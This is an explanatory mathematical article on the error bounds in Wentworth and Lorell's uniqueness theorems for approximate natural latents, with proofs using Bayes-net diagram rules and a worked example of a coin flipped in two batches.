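# Error bounds in the uniqueness theorems for approximate natural latents

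## Natural latents and how their errors are measured

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between several parts of the world and that an observer can recover from each part separately. Temperature is the usual example. If an observer knows the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, the molecules in one chunk give no further help in predicting those in a distant chunk. Measuring either chunk is also enough to find the temperature. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who publish most of their work on the forum LessWrong, have developed the idea since 2023 as a possible explanation of why some concepts are less arbitrary than others.

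The central result is a uniqueness theorem. If two variables are both natural latents over the same parts of the world, they carry the same information, even if two people or two machines arrived at them in different ways. Real variables almost never meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem's usefulness depends on its error bounds, which limit how much two variables that nearly qualify can differ. The errors are measured in bits throughout.

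### A coin flipped in two batches

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches, X1 and X2, are the observables, the parts of the data whose joint distribution everyone takes as given. The bias, Λ, is a latent, which in this theory means any further variable defined by its conditional distribution given the observables. For the bias, that distribution is what Carol should believe about the bias after seeing both batches. She can introduce other latents over the same flips, such as the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often in that batch.

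The entropy H(Y) of a variable Y is the average number of bits needed to specify its value, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average number that someone who knows X still needs. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much knowing X reduces the number of bits needed, and conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of log2(P/Q) over draws from P. It equals the average number of extra bits per draw needed to encode data from P with a code built for Q, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

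Under Carol's uniform prior, her two batches share about 3.88 bits of mutual information. A natural latent over them must capture all of that information and nothing else.

### Mediation

A latent mediates between the observables when they are independent given its value:

P[X1,X2|Λ] = P[X1|Λ] · P[X2|Λ]

The bias does this exactly. Someone who knows the true bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

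Wentworth and Lorell draw the condition as a small Bayes net, a diagram with arrows from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2. Most authors use such diagrams to define a distribution. Under the convention of *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, the distribution comes first and the diagram is a claim about it, true if the distribution factorizes along the arrows. When the claim is only roughly true, its error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factorized version. For mediation this divergence simplifies, because P[Λ] appears on both sides and cancels:

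D(P[Λ,X1,X2] ‖ P[Λ]·P[X1|Λ]·P[X2|Λ]) = E[log2 (P[X1,X2|Λ] / (P[X1|Λ]·P[X2|Λ]))] = I(X1;X2|Λ)

The mediation error, ε_med, is the mutual information that remains between the observables once the latent is known. The bias has ε_med = 0. The median of the first batch has a large error, about 2.94 bits, because knowing that heads came up more often leaves a wide range of possible biases. The exact count in the first batch would narrow that range a great deal and so help predict the second batch.

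With n observables the same divergence becomes the total correlation given Λ:

H(X1|Λ) + … + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X1,…,Xn|Λ)

Checking the observables only in pairs can miss dependence among them. For example, take two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third, and the total correlation of all three is 1 bit.

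### Redundancy

Mediation alone is easy to satisfy. The first batch, X1, mediates perfectly between itself and the second, X2, because once X1 is known, there is nothing more to learn about it. But X1 also contains the order of heads and tails, which has no bearing on X2. The redundancy condition excludes such detail, and it has a strict and a loose version.

In the strict version, each observable on its own determines the latent, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell draw this as Λ ← X1 → Λ, with the same variable appearing twice. The diagram means that a second copy of Λ adds no information once X1 is known, which is possible only if X1 determines Λ. The error is again the KL divergence of the true distribution from the factorized one. The true distribution is nonzero only where the two copies agree, and there it equals P[X1]·P[Λ|X1], while the factorized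 distribution equals P[X1]·P[Λ|X1]². Dividing the first by the second gives 1/P[Λ|X1], and the average of its logarithm is H(Λ|X1). A latent with small mediation error and with H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) both at most ε_red is a deterministic natural latent.

Carol's median has a low redundancy error. Her first batch determines it exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of it unknown, nearly all from coins whose bias is close to one half. The bias itself fails the redundancy condition, because no finite number of bits specifies a real number. Rounding the bias helps, but a thousand flips determine it only to within a percentage point or two, so every binary digit past about the seventh adds close to a full bit to H(Λ|X1). Coarser rounding lowers the redundancy error but raises the mediation error, and the median is comparable to a very coarse rounding.

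The loose version drops the demand that anyone be able to pin Λ down. It asks only that each observable be as informative about Λ as all of them together. In a diagram, X2 → X1 → Λ, the latent depends on the second observable only by way of the first. Both the true distribution and the factorized one contain P[X1,X2], which cancels, and what remains is

E[log2 (P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X1])] = I(Λ;X2|X1)

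with I(Λ;X1|X2) for the mirror-image diagram. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* explains the first of these as the information about X2 that the latent holds and X1 lacks. A latent with small mediation error and with both quantities at most ε_red is a stochastic natural latent.

By this measure, the bias is a fairly good natural latent. A second batch of 1,000 flips adds about 0.50 bits to what the first revealed about the bias, compared with the 3.88 bits the batches share. Longer batches would not reduce the 0.50 bits, because doubling the number of flips adds about half a bit of information about a smoothly distributed bias, however many flips came before. But the shared information keeps growing with batch length, so the error shrinks relative to it.

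The two redundancy errors differ by a single term:

I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after all the variables have been observed. It is never negative, so a deterministic natural latent is always a stochastic one with errors no larger. The converse is false, as we can see by appending the roll of a die in another room to any natural latent. The die is independent of the coin flips, so the mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors do not change. But H(Λ|X1) rises by log2 6, about 2.58 bits, so the enlarged latent is not deterministic.

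The surplus can be less obviously junk, as in an everyday example from a commenter under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post whose proof later failed. Room temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether someone's skin has goose pimples. Given the temperature, the two are roughly independent, and given the mirror, the skin adds little information about the temperature. The mirror shows only which of two ranges the temperature is in, and that yes-or-no variable is the deterministic latent. Another commenter pointed out that the example only works if fog and goose pimples set in at roughly the same temperature. Whether a deterministic latent can always replace a stochastic one with only a modest increase in error is a hard question, which a much later theorem answers.

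### More than two observables

With more than two observables, the redundancy condition has two versions. Any-one redundancy requires that each observable alone suffice to recover the latent Λ, so the errors are H(Λ|Xi) for every i. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which any small patch of a photograph of it reveals. All-but-one redundancy is weaker and requires only that the remaining observables suffice when any one is missing. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* motivates it with an agent who cares about a quantity so widely duplicated that ignoring any one observable loses almost nothing. With only two observables, the two versions are the same. Each version also has a stochastic form, with conditional mutual information in place of entropy.

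If each of the 1,000 flips in Carol's first batch counts as a separate observable, the same latent is a very poor natural latent under the any-one definition and a very good one under the other. One flip gives about 0.28 bits of information about the bias and the whole batch gives 4.38, so the any-one error in its stochastic form is about 4.10 bits. Leaving out a single flip loses only about 0.0007 bits. Grouping the flips into two large batches avoids the problem, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend chunking observables before applying the theorems.

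Any-one redundancy implies all-but-one redundancy with no larger error, since whatever one observable determines, a set containing it determines too.

### The exact theorem, and why anyone wanted it

Wentworth and Lorell start from W. V. O. Quine's point that two theories can agree on everything observable and have completely different internal structures. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2 but explain them with different latents. They ask whether Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's if she knows nothing about his model except that his latent also mediates. Alice could be a scientist who hopes her concepts will carry over to the next theory, or a person who hopes an AI system represents what she means by "tulip".

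The exact theorem gives her that assurance if her latent is natural. By the theorem, if one latent mediates between the observables and each observable alone determines a second latent, then the first latent determines the second. To see why with two observables, suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ' = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Given Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. Since both equal Λ', Λ' is independent of itself given Λ, so it has only one possible value once Λ is fixed.

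Uniqueness follows in the exact case because a mediator determines every redundant variable. If Λ and Λ' are both exact deterministic natural latents, each is both a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other, and the two differ only in how their values are labelled. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others.

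Redundancy is necessary for Alice's latent to be a function of whatever mediator Bob chooses. Bob can choose X1 or X2 itself, since each mediates trivially. Her latent must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. Meeting this condition makes her latent natural only if it is also a mediator. A constant, for example, is a function of everything Bob could choose, but it doesn't explain any dependence between X1 and X2.

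The guarantee is weaker for exact stochastic latents. If we append one die roll to Alice's latent and the roll of a different die to Bob's, neither latent is a function of the other any more, although they still agree on everything about the coin. This is the main reason Wentworth and Lorell prefer deterministic latents.

### Blocks

A distribution that has an exact natural latent must have a particular shape. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* draws it as a grid, with the values of X1 on one axis, the values of X2 on the other, and shading to show probability. In its simplest example, each observable has ten values, and all the probability is spread evenly over two five-by-five blocks. The guide illustrates this with a field of tulips and sunflowers, where X1 is a plant's height and X2 is the colour of its flower. Learning the height rules out half the colours, so the observables share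 log2 10 − log2 5 = 1 bit of information.

The natural latent is the block label, here the species. Redundancy holds because each value of X1 belongs to only one block, as does each value of X2. Mediation holds because the observables are independent within a block. The blocks need not be uniform, equal in size or visible. Shuffling the rows and columns hides them without changing any of the errors.

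The guide also considers two other latents over the same grid that fail: a constant, which captures nothing, and an "everything" latent, which records the exact pair of values.

| Latent over the two-block grid | Mediation error | Larger stochastic redundancy error | Larger deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 itself | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
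| The pair (X1, X2) | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Block label plus an unrelated fair coin toss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(All values are in bits; 2.32 is log2 5, the uncertainty within a block.)

Exact stochastic latents also need blocks. If X1 and X2 are equally informative about Λ, then Λ has the same distribution for any two cells of the grid that share a row or a column, and hence for all the cells of a block. Anything Λ contains beyond the block label is therefore noise, unrelated to where in the block the observables fall. Removing this noise from an exact latent always leaves a deterministic natural latent.

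The blocks also show that exact natural latents are rare. If every combination of values has nonzero probability, the whole grid is one block, so the only candidate is a constant, and a constant mediates only between observables that are already independent. Carol's coin, for example, could land heads 700 times in the first batch and 300 times in the second. The probability of this is tiny, but because it isn't zero, there is no exact natural latent over her flips.

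### What an error bound has to supply

If the blocks are not perfectly separate, and 1% of the plants have the height of one species and the colour of the other, then "species judged by height" and "species judged by colour" are different variables. Each still mediates exactly between height and colour. Each is a function of one observable and has an entropy of 0.081 bits given the other observable, so both are deterministic natural latents with ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.081. The entropy of either variable given the other variable is also 0.081 bits.

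The approximate theorem has to bound that last quantity, H(Λ'|Λ). It takes one line to compute here because both latents are known, but Alice doesn't know Bob's latent. She can measure the errors of her own latent and assume a limit on the errors of his. From those numbers alone, she needs an upper bound on how much of her latent would remain unknown given his. For full uniqueness, she also needs an upper bound on how much of his would remain unknown given hers.

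An upper bound on H(Λ'|Λ) in bits also limits how often the best guess of Λ' from Λ is wrong. By a standard inequality, the probability of error is at most half of H(Λ'|Λ). In the plant example, this gives a bound of about 4%, while the true error rate is 1%.

The upper bound on H(Λ'|Λ) should fall to zero as the errors do, and it must be smaller than H(Λ'), which is an upper bound even without the theorem. A two-valued latent, such as the species or Carol's median, has at most 1 bit of entropy, so a bound of 1 bit or more is vacuous because it would hold even if Bob's latent had nothing to do with Alice's.

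## What each step of a diagram proof costs

Wentworth and Lorell prove their uniqueness theorems by starting with diagrams that hold approximately, such as the mediation condition for one latent and the redundancy conditions for another, and applying a few rules until they reach a diagram in which the first latent determines the second. Each rule has a bound on how much error it can add. The error bound in the final theorem is the sum of the starting errors and these bounds, so a loose bound for any rule makes the final bound loose too.

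### One error term per variable

All the prices follow from one decomposition of a diagram's error. Put the variables in an order in which every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one. For any distribution, the chain rule of probability gives

P[X1,…,Xn] = P[X1] · P[X2|X1] · … · P[Xn|X1,…,Xn−1]

A diagram keeps only some of the earlier variables in each factor, namely the parents of Xi, written pa(i), which are the variables with arrows into Xi. Write X<i for all the variables before Xi. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the factorized one then splits into a sum:

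error = Σi E[log2 (P[Xi|X<i] / P[Xi|pa(i)])] = Σi I(Xi; X<i | pa(i))

Each term is the number of bits of information the earlier variables add about Xi beyond what its parents provide. No term can be negative. In the mediation diagram, with the order Λ, X1, X2, the first two terms are zero, and the X2 term is the whole error, I(X1;X2|Λ).

### Rerooting

The cheapest rule reverses arrows in a chain. If X → Y → Z is the diagram, its factorized distribution is

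P[X]·P[Y|X]·P[Z|Y] = P[X,Y]·P[Z|Y] = P[Y]·P[X|Y]·P[Z|Y]

The last expression is the factorization for X ← Y → Z, in which Y is the root. Both diagrams give the same distribution, so their errors are equal and rerooting adds no error. Repeating the step can move the root to any variable in a chain, and the same argument works for trees.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* illustrates this with a widget on an assembly line, where an error at one step causes errors at later ones. A simulation could sample the widget's state after step 3 first, then work backwards to steps 2 and 1 and forwards to step 4. This gets the causal order wrong, but it produces the same joint distribution.

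Rerooting can, however, move error from one variable to another. In the three-variable chain, the total error is always I(X;Z|Y), but it is assigned to Z when X is the root and to X when Z is the root. Anyone tracking each variable's error separately has to recalculate those errors after rerooting.

### Factorization transfer and bookkeeping

The next rule involves a second distribution, Q, which factorizes exactly according to some diagram. If the KL divergence from the true distribution P to Q is at most ε, then P satisfies the same diagram with an error of at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell call this factorization transfer. The proof splits the divergence by variable and inserts P[Xi|pa(i)] into each ratio:

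D(P‖Q) = Σi E[log2 (P[Xi|X<i] / P[Xi|pa(i)])] + Σi E[log2 (P[Xi|pa(i)] / Q[Xi|pa(i)])]

The first sum is P's error on the diagram. The second is an average of KL divergences, so it is never negative, and dropping it gives the rule.

Suppose two coins land heads together with probability 0.4, and each of the other three outcomes has probability 0.2. Let P be their joint distribution, and let Q be the distribution of two fair, independent coins. The divergence from P to Q is 0.078 bits, so the rule guarantees that the coins under P are independent to within 0.078 bits. Their mutual information is only 0.020 bits. The other 0.058 bits come from each coin's bias towards heads, which doesn't affect independence.

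Factorization transfer implies the bookkeeping rule that moving to a weaker diagram never raises the error. Suppose G2 is weaker than G1, meaning that every distribution that factorizes according to G1 also factorizes according to G2. Let Q be the product of G1's factors, each computed from P. P's error on G1 is defined as the divergence from P to Q. Since Q also factorizes according to G2, factorization transfer implies that P's error on G2 is no larger than its error on G1.

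Adding an arrow from A to Xi, where A comes before Xi, lowers the term for Xi by exactly I(Xi; A | pa(i)) and leaves the other terms unchanged. The proofs' error bounds usually omit this reduction.

Another case is reading an independence off a diagram by d-separation, the standard graphical test for which independencies a diagram implies. This often means discarding variables that the conclusion doesn't mention, which cannot increase a KL divergence either. In *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Kenig (2023) independently used the theory of entropy inequalities to prove that the error in any independence obtained by d-separation is at most the sum of the errors in the independencies that define the diagram. This is the per-variable sum above. She also gives a family of cases where the error equals this sum, so no smaller multiple of the sum would bound the error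 for every diagram.

A factor of 1 is low for the field. The general bound that Kenig cites has a factor of (2^n)! for conclusions derived from an arbitrary set of premises about n variables using the basic rules of conditional independence. With only three variables, that factor is 40,320.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, the original post on these rules, listed several bookkeeping moves separately, and one of them was wrong. It allowed any reordering of a group of variables in which each has an arrow to or from every other, provided no loops appeared. This fails for A → B → C when all three variables are copies of one fair coin toss. That diagram holds exactly, but reversing the arrow between B and C gives A → B ← C, which requires A and C to be independent and has an error of 1 bit. The post now has a correction that limits the move to groups with no arrows coming in from outside,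 and a link to the general rule, which replaced the list in October 2024.

Chickering's *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* (2002) proves that if one diagram implies another, a finite sequence of added arrows and "covered" reversals turns the first into the second. An arrow from X to Y is covered when Y's parents are X and all of X's parents. The arrow from B to C above was not covered, since B had a parent that C lacked. Reversing a covered arrow leaves the error unchanged, because P[X|pa]·P[Y|X,pa] and P[Y|pa]·P[X|Y,pa] both equal P[X,Y|pa], where pa is the set of X's parents before the reversal. Adding an arrow can lower the error but not raise it, so no bookkeeping step over a fixed set of variables increases the error.

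### The splicing rule

The splicing rule, which Wentworth and Lorell call the Frankenstein rule, combines several diagrams, whereas the rules so far start from one. If the same distribution satisfies all of the diagrams, we can build a new diagram by choosing, for each variable, which of the old ones to take its parents from.

The diagrams must share an ordering of the variables in which no arrow runs backwards. Without this condition, the rule would prove that any two variables are independent. Every pair of variables satisfies both A → B and B → A with zero error. A has no parents in the first diagram and B has none in the second, so splicing those two choices would leave a diagram with no arrows.

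To find the price, write pa_j(i) for the parents of Xi in diagram j, and let σ(i) be the diagram from which we take the parents of Xi. The error of the spliced diagram is

Σi I(Xi; X<i | pa_σ(i)(i))

For each variable, Wentworth and Lorell then add the corresponding terms from all the diagrams that the splice didn't use. These terms are non-negative, so the total can only grow:

Σi I(Xi; X<i | pa_σ(i)(i)) ≤ Σj Σi I(Xi; X<i | pa_j(i)) = Σj εj

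where εj is the error of diagram j. The spliced diagram's error is at most the sum of the errors of all the diagrams.

Carol's coin is a small example of how much this overcounts. She flips it three times, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Three heads and three tails each have probability 1/4, and the other six sequences have probability 1/12 each. We use three diagrams. Diagram j has no arrows to or from flip j and one arrow from the earlier to the later of the other two flips, so under it flip j is independent of the other two. If we splice the diagrams by taking each flip's parents from the diagram that isolates that flip, we get a diagram with no arrows, under which all three flips are independent.

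| Error term, in bits | Diagram 1 | Diagram 2 | Diagram 3 | Term used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second flip | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Third flip | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Total | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.208 |

The simple rule adds the three diagram totals and gives a bound of 0.377 bits. The actual error is 0.208 bits, so 0.170 bits of the bound (45%) come from terms the splice never used.

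The sharper count adds only the terms in the last column, whose sum is the exact error of the spliced diagram. If we know only an upper limit on each term, the sum of those limits is still a valid bound. The post describes this version as a little more complicated and mildly tighter, especially when there are many diagrams.

How much tighter the bound can be depends on the distribution. Wentworth and Lorell call the step from "each variable is independent of the others" to "all are independent" the joint independence rule. Its conditional form applies to mediation with more than two observables. If each observable shares few bits with the rest once the latent is known, the mediation error is at most the sum of those amounts. The actual error for this step is the total correlation, and *Multivariate information measures* (2011) derives an identity showing that the sum exceeds it by exactly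 the dual total correlation, another measure of dependence.

| Variables | Simple bound | Actual error | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flips of Carol's coin | 0.163 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Three flips of Carol's coin | 0.377 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| Three copies of one fair toss | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two fair tosses and a record of whether they match | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Nine fair tosses and a record of whether the number of heads is even | 10 | 1 | 9 |

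(All values are in bits.)

The bound in the last row is ten times too large because the simple rule counts one constraint ten times. Any nine of the ten variables determine the tenth, so each starting diagram has an error of 1 bit, but all ten errors come from that one constraint.

For splicing in general, though, we can't lower the simple bound without knowing how the errors divide among the variables. Let A and B be copies of one fair coin toss, and C and D copies of another. One diagram has only the arrow from C to D, so its 1 bit of error falls on B. The other has only the arrow from A to B, so its 1 bit of error falls on D. If we take B's parents from the first diagram and D's from the second, the result has no arrows and an error of 2 bits, the sum of the two diagrams' errors.

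### An implication with no finite price

Kenig proves that some exact implications between independencies have no approximate version, even with a poor constant. Her example is the intersection axiom, which says that if A is independent of B given C, and of C given B, then A is independent of the pair (B, C). The axiom holds exactly whenever all combinations of values have nonzero probability. But even for such distributions, no finite multiple of the errors in the two premises bounds the error in the conclusion.

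Her counterexample is built on three variables, A, B and C, which each take the value 0 or 1 and nearly always agree. All three agree 99.4% of the time, equally often on 0 and on 1, and each of the six mixed combinations has a probability of 0.1%. Someone who knows C learns only 0.013 bits more about A from B, and the same is true with B and C exchanged. Yet B and C together give 0.975 bits of information about A. As disagreements become rarer, the first two quantities go to zero and the third goes to 1 bit.

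Splicing could not have produced the faulty conclusion, in which A has no parents, because A has a parent in both premises, C in one and B in the other.

The failure leaves room for useful approximate natural latents. If we substitute a latent for A and the observables X1 and X2 for B and C, the axiom's two premises become the stochastic redundancy conditions. The axiom therefore also shows why data in which every combination is possible, such as Carol's flips, have no useful exact latent. If the axiom held approximately with only a modest increase in error, every approximate latent over such data would be nearly useless too, but the coin's bias is a useful one.

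### Attaching a copy of a latent

The proof for deterministic latents depends on one more rule, which Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose X nearly determines Y, so that H(Y|X) is small. Then in any diagram that contains X, we can attach another copy of Y with a single arrow from X, and the error rises by at most H(Y|X).

To derive this, let Z stand for all the other variables in the diagram, and let Q[X,Z] be its factorized distribution. Attaching Y multiplies Q by P[Y|X], and the new error is

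D(P[X,Y,Z] ‖ Q[X,Z]·P[Y|X]) = D(P[X,Z] ‖ Q[X,Z]) + I(Y;Z|X)

The first term on the right is the error before Y is attached, and the second is exactly the error that attaching Y adds. The added error is at most H(Y|X), because the other variables can't provide more information about Y than is still unknown given X. In the per-variable account, Y goes last in the order and has its own term.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), which stated the lemma before the paper did, includes a minimal case. The diagram X → Z holds for any two variables, so its error is zero. Attaching Y to X gives Y ← X → Z, with an error of at most H(Y|X). This bound is the inequality I(Y;Z|X) ≤ H(Y|X).

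Attaching Y to X in a diagram adds at most H(Y|X) to the error, and the exact amount depends on what else the diagram contains. For example, the second batch of Carol's flips leaves 0.058 bits of the median of her first batch of 1,000 flips unknown. Attaching that median to the second batch adds the full 0.058 bits if the diagram also contains the first batch, which determines the median, but only about 0.017 bits if the diagram contains just the bias and the second batch. The step also adds the full H(Y|X) whenever the diagram already contains a copy of Y. This happens in the uniqueness proof for two observables, which attaches two copies of the same latent, one to each observable, before discarding the observables.

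The lemma is little help with noisy latents. If Alice's latent includes an unrelated die roll, the error term H(Λ|X1) is large. The stitching rule partly makes up for this. It joins two diagrams that share some variables, and the error bound for the combined diagram is the sum of their errors plus the dependence between the unshared variables given the shared ones. In the uniqueness proofs, the shared variables are the observables and the unshared ones are the two agents' latents. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the latents are connected only through the observables, so the extra dependence is zero.

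For example, we can stitch the mediation diagram for Bob's latent, X1 ← Λ → X2, to the redundancy diagram for Alice's, X2 → X1 → Λ'. This attaches Λ' to X1 in Bob's diagram, with an error of at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1). The die adds nothing to either term. But this step attaches only one copy of Λ'. A second copy would have to match the first, including the die roll, so the full entropy would enter the bound again. Proofs for stochastic latents therefore have to splice diagrams instead.

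All these rules measure error against the true distribution. None of them allows replacing that distribution with a factorized version and then factorizing the replacement again, a step that later caused trouble.

### Where slack enters

The first source of slack is non-negative terms that a proof includes in the bound but doesn't use. Splicing adds these terms explicitly, and bookkeeping leaves them in whenever a weaker diagram has less error than the one before it. Tracking the error separately for each variable removes the excess from splicing, but only if the individual terms are known. Alice can calculate them for her own latent. For Bob's, she may have only a limit on their total, in which case she has to assume the worst possible split of that total among the terms.

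The second source of looseness in the bound is replacing several errors with their maximum. The two redundancy errors of a latent, H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2), enter the uniqueness proof separately, one for each copy that the proof attaches. Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem with a single ε_red for both, so the bound contains 2ε_red where the proof needs only the sum of the two errors. For Carol's median, the errors are zero and 0.058 bits. The theorem as stated gives a bound of about 0.12 bits, while adding the errors separately gives 0.058, a calculation that Wentworth and Lorell leave to the reader as an exercise. With two observables, using the maximum at most doubles this part of the bound, and does so exactly when one of the errors is zero. It makes no difference when the errors are equal.

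## The uniqueness bound for two observables

The theorem that Wentworth and Lorell published in September 2025 concerns two latents over the same observables, one that mediates and one that is redundant. Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2 with an error of at most ε_med, and each observable alone determines Λ' to within ε_red bits, so that H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2) are both at most ε_red. Then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

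The theorem requires no other assumption. Λ doesn't have to be redundant, Λ' doesn't have to mediate, and the two latents may be related in ways that don't go through the observables. When both errors are zero, the bound is zero and the exact theorem follows.

If Λ' is Alice's latent and Λ is Bob's, the bound limits how much uncertainty about Λ' remains once Λ is known. It depends on Alice's redundancy errors, which she can measure, and on Bob's mediation error, which she has to assume. It does not depend on Alice's own mediation error.

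### The proof in diagrams

The proof starts from the mediation diagram, X1 ← Λ → X2, which has an error of at most ε_med. By the Dangly Bit Lemma, attaching a copy of Λ' to X1 adds at most H(Λ'|X1), and attaching another copy to X2 adds at most H(Λ'|X2). The diagram is now

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'

and its error is at most ε_med + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2). The last step drops X1 and X2, which cannot increase a KL divergence. What remains is a distribution that factorizes along Λ' ← Λ → Λ', though its conditional probabilities may differ from the true ones. Factorization transfer allows for that difference, so the true distribution satisfies Λ' ← Λ → Λ' with no more error than before. The error of that diagram is H(Λ'|Λ), which completes the proof. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already given the same argument in 2024.

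The proof needs both branches. A reader of the forum version suggested that redundancy over a single observable might be enough, and Wentworth and Lorell replied that with only one there is no second branch to attach a copy to. The theorem would fail with a single observable X1, because a constant would trivially mediate and X1 determines itself, but a constant does not determine X1.

### The same bound from entropies

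A short derivation without diagrams gives the same result and makes it easier to see what the bound leaves out. Learning X1 can reduce the uncertainty about Λ' by only so much, and what is left is at most H(Λ'|X1):

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1)

The remaining task is to limit I(Λ';X1|Λ), the information that X1 gives about Λ' beyond what Λ gives. The pair (Λ',X2) tells us at least as much about X1 as Λ' does alone, so

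I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X2)

Adding the two lines gives the theorem with each redundancy error in its own place:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2)

If we keep the terms that these inequalities discard, we get the exact gap between the right-hand side and the left:

gap = I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ') + I(Λ;Λ'|X1) + I(Λ;Λ'|X2) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1,X2)

The term I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ') is the dependence between the observables that neither latent explains. The bound includes all the dependence that Λ fails to explain, but only the part that Λ' explains can make the two latents differ. The next two terms measure how much Λ helps in predicting Λ' from a single observable. The last term is noise in Λ' that would remain even if every other variable were known. Alice can't calculate the gap without knowing Bob's latent, but when both latents are known, it accounts for all the slack in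 the bound.

### Applying it in both directions

If both latents are natural, we can apply the theorem twice with the roles exchanged. Bob's mediation error and Alice's redundancy errors limit what his latent leaves unknown of hers. Her mediation error and his redundancy errors limit what hers leaves unknown of his. If all six errors are at most ε, then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ 3ε and H(Λ|Λ') ≤ 3ε

Wentworth and Lorell call such latents approximately isomorphic. The errors don't build up when more agents join. If Alice, Bob and Carol each have a latent that is natural to within ε, the theorem applies directly to Bob and Carol, so their latents are also within 3ε of each other without translating through Alice's.

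*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy means that some function of one latent equals the other with high probability. It does, because the best guess's probability of error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. For example, if all errors are 0.02 bits, Alice could translate Bob's latent into hers and be wrong at most 3% of the time.

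The converse fails, because two latents can agree on almost every occasion and still fail the entropy conditions badly. For example, a latent might usually record only a plant's species but, in a random 1% of cases, also contain 1,000 fresh coin flips. Someone who knows the species can guess the latent correctly at least 99% of the time by ignoring the flips, yet the flips alone contribute 10 bits of entropy.

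### Carol's median

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Λ is the coin's bias and Λ' is the median of Carol's first batch. The only nonzero error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median that remain once the second batch is known.

To calculate that figure, they need only the number of heads in each batch, N1 and N2, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. Under the uniform prior, every value of N2 from 0 to n = 1,000 is equally likely. The distribution of the other count is

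P[N1|N2] = C(N1+N2, N1) · C(2n−N1−N2, n−N1) / C(2n+1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Wentworth and Lorell's script adds up these probabilities for N1 below 500 and for N1 of 500 or more, takes the entropy of that two-way split, and averages it over N2. They check the result with a rough argument. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in real doubt only for biases in a band around one half that holds about 6% of the prior, and there it has about 1 bit of entropy.

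The published bound is therefore about 0.12 bits. The separate bound, which counts each redundancy error once, is 0.058 bits. A reader of the forum version justified the separate bound by pointing out that each branch of the diagram uses one of the two redundancy conditions and that the errors add.

Neither figure is the true value of H(Λ'|Λ), which the paper doesn't calculate. A normal approximation gives it. If the bias is p, close to one half, the share of heads in the first batch is roughly normal around p with a standard deviation of 1/(2√1000), or 0.0158. The median is therefore heads with probability Φ((p − ½)/0.0158), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging the entropy of that event over all values of p gives

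H(Λ'|Λ) ≈ 0.0158 × 2.61 ≈ 0.041 bits

where 2.61 is the area under the curve of the entropy against (p − ½)/0.0158.

Someone who has only the second batch is also uncertain about the bias, and this uncertainty is as large as the spread of the first batch around the bias. The combined standard deviation is therefore √2 times larger, and the entropy rises by the same factor, from 0.041 to 0.058. Hence the separate bound is √2 times the true value and the published bound is 2√2 (about 2.8) times the true value, for any batches long enough for the approximation to hold. The true value and both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so with batches of 100,000 flips they would be a tenth as large.

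By the gap formula, the remaining 0.017 bits are all I(Λ;Λ'|X2), the information that the true bias gives about Carol's median beyond what the second batch gives. That slack is unavoidable if Carol doesn't know which mediator Bob uses, because he could use the second batch itself, which mediates exactly and leaves 0.058 bits of her median unknown. The separate bound is therefore the correct worst case for her median, and the true bias leaves less of the median unknown than that.

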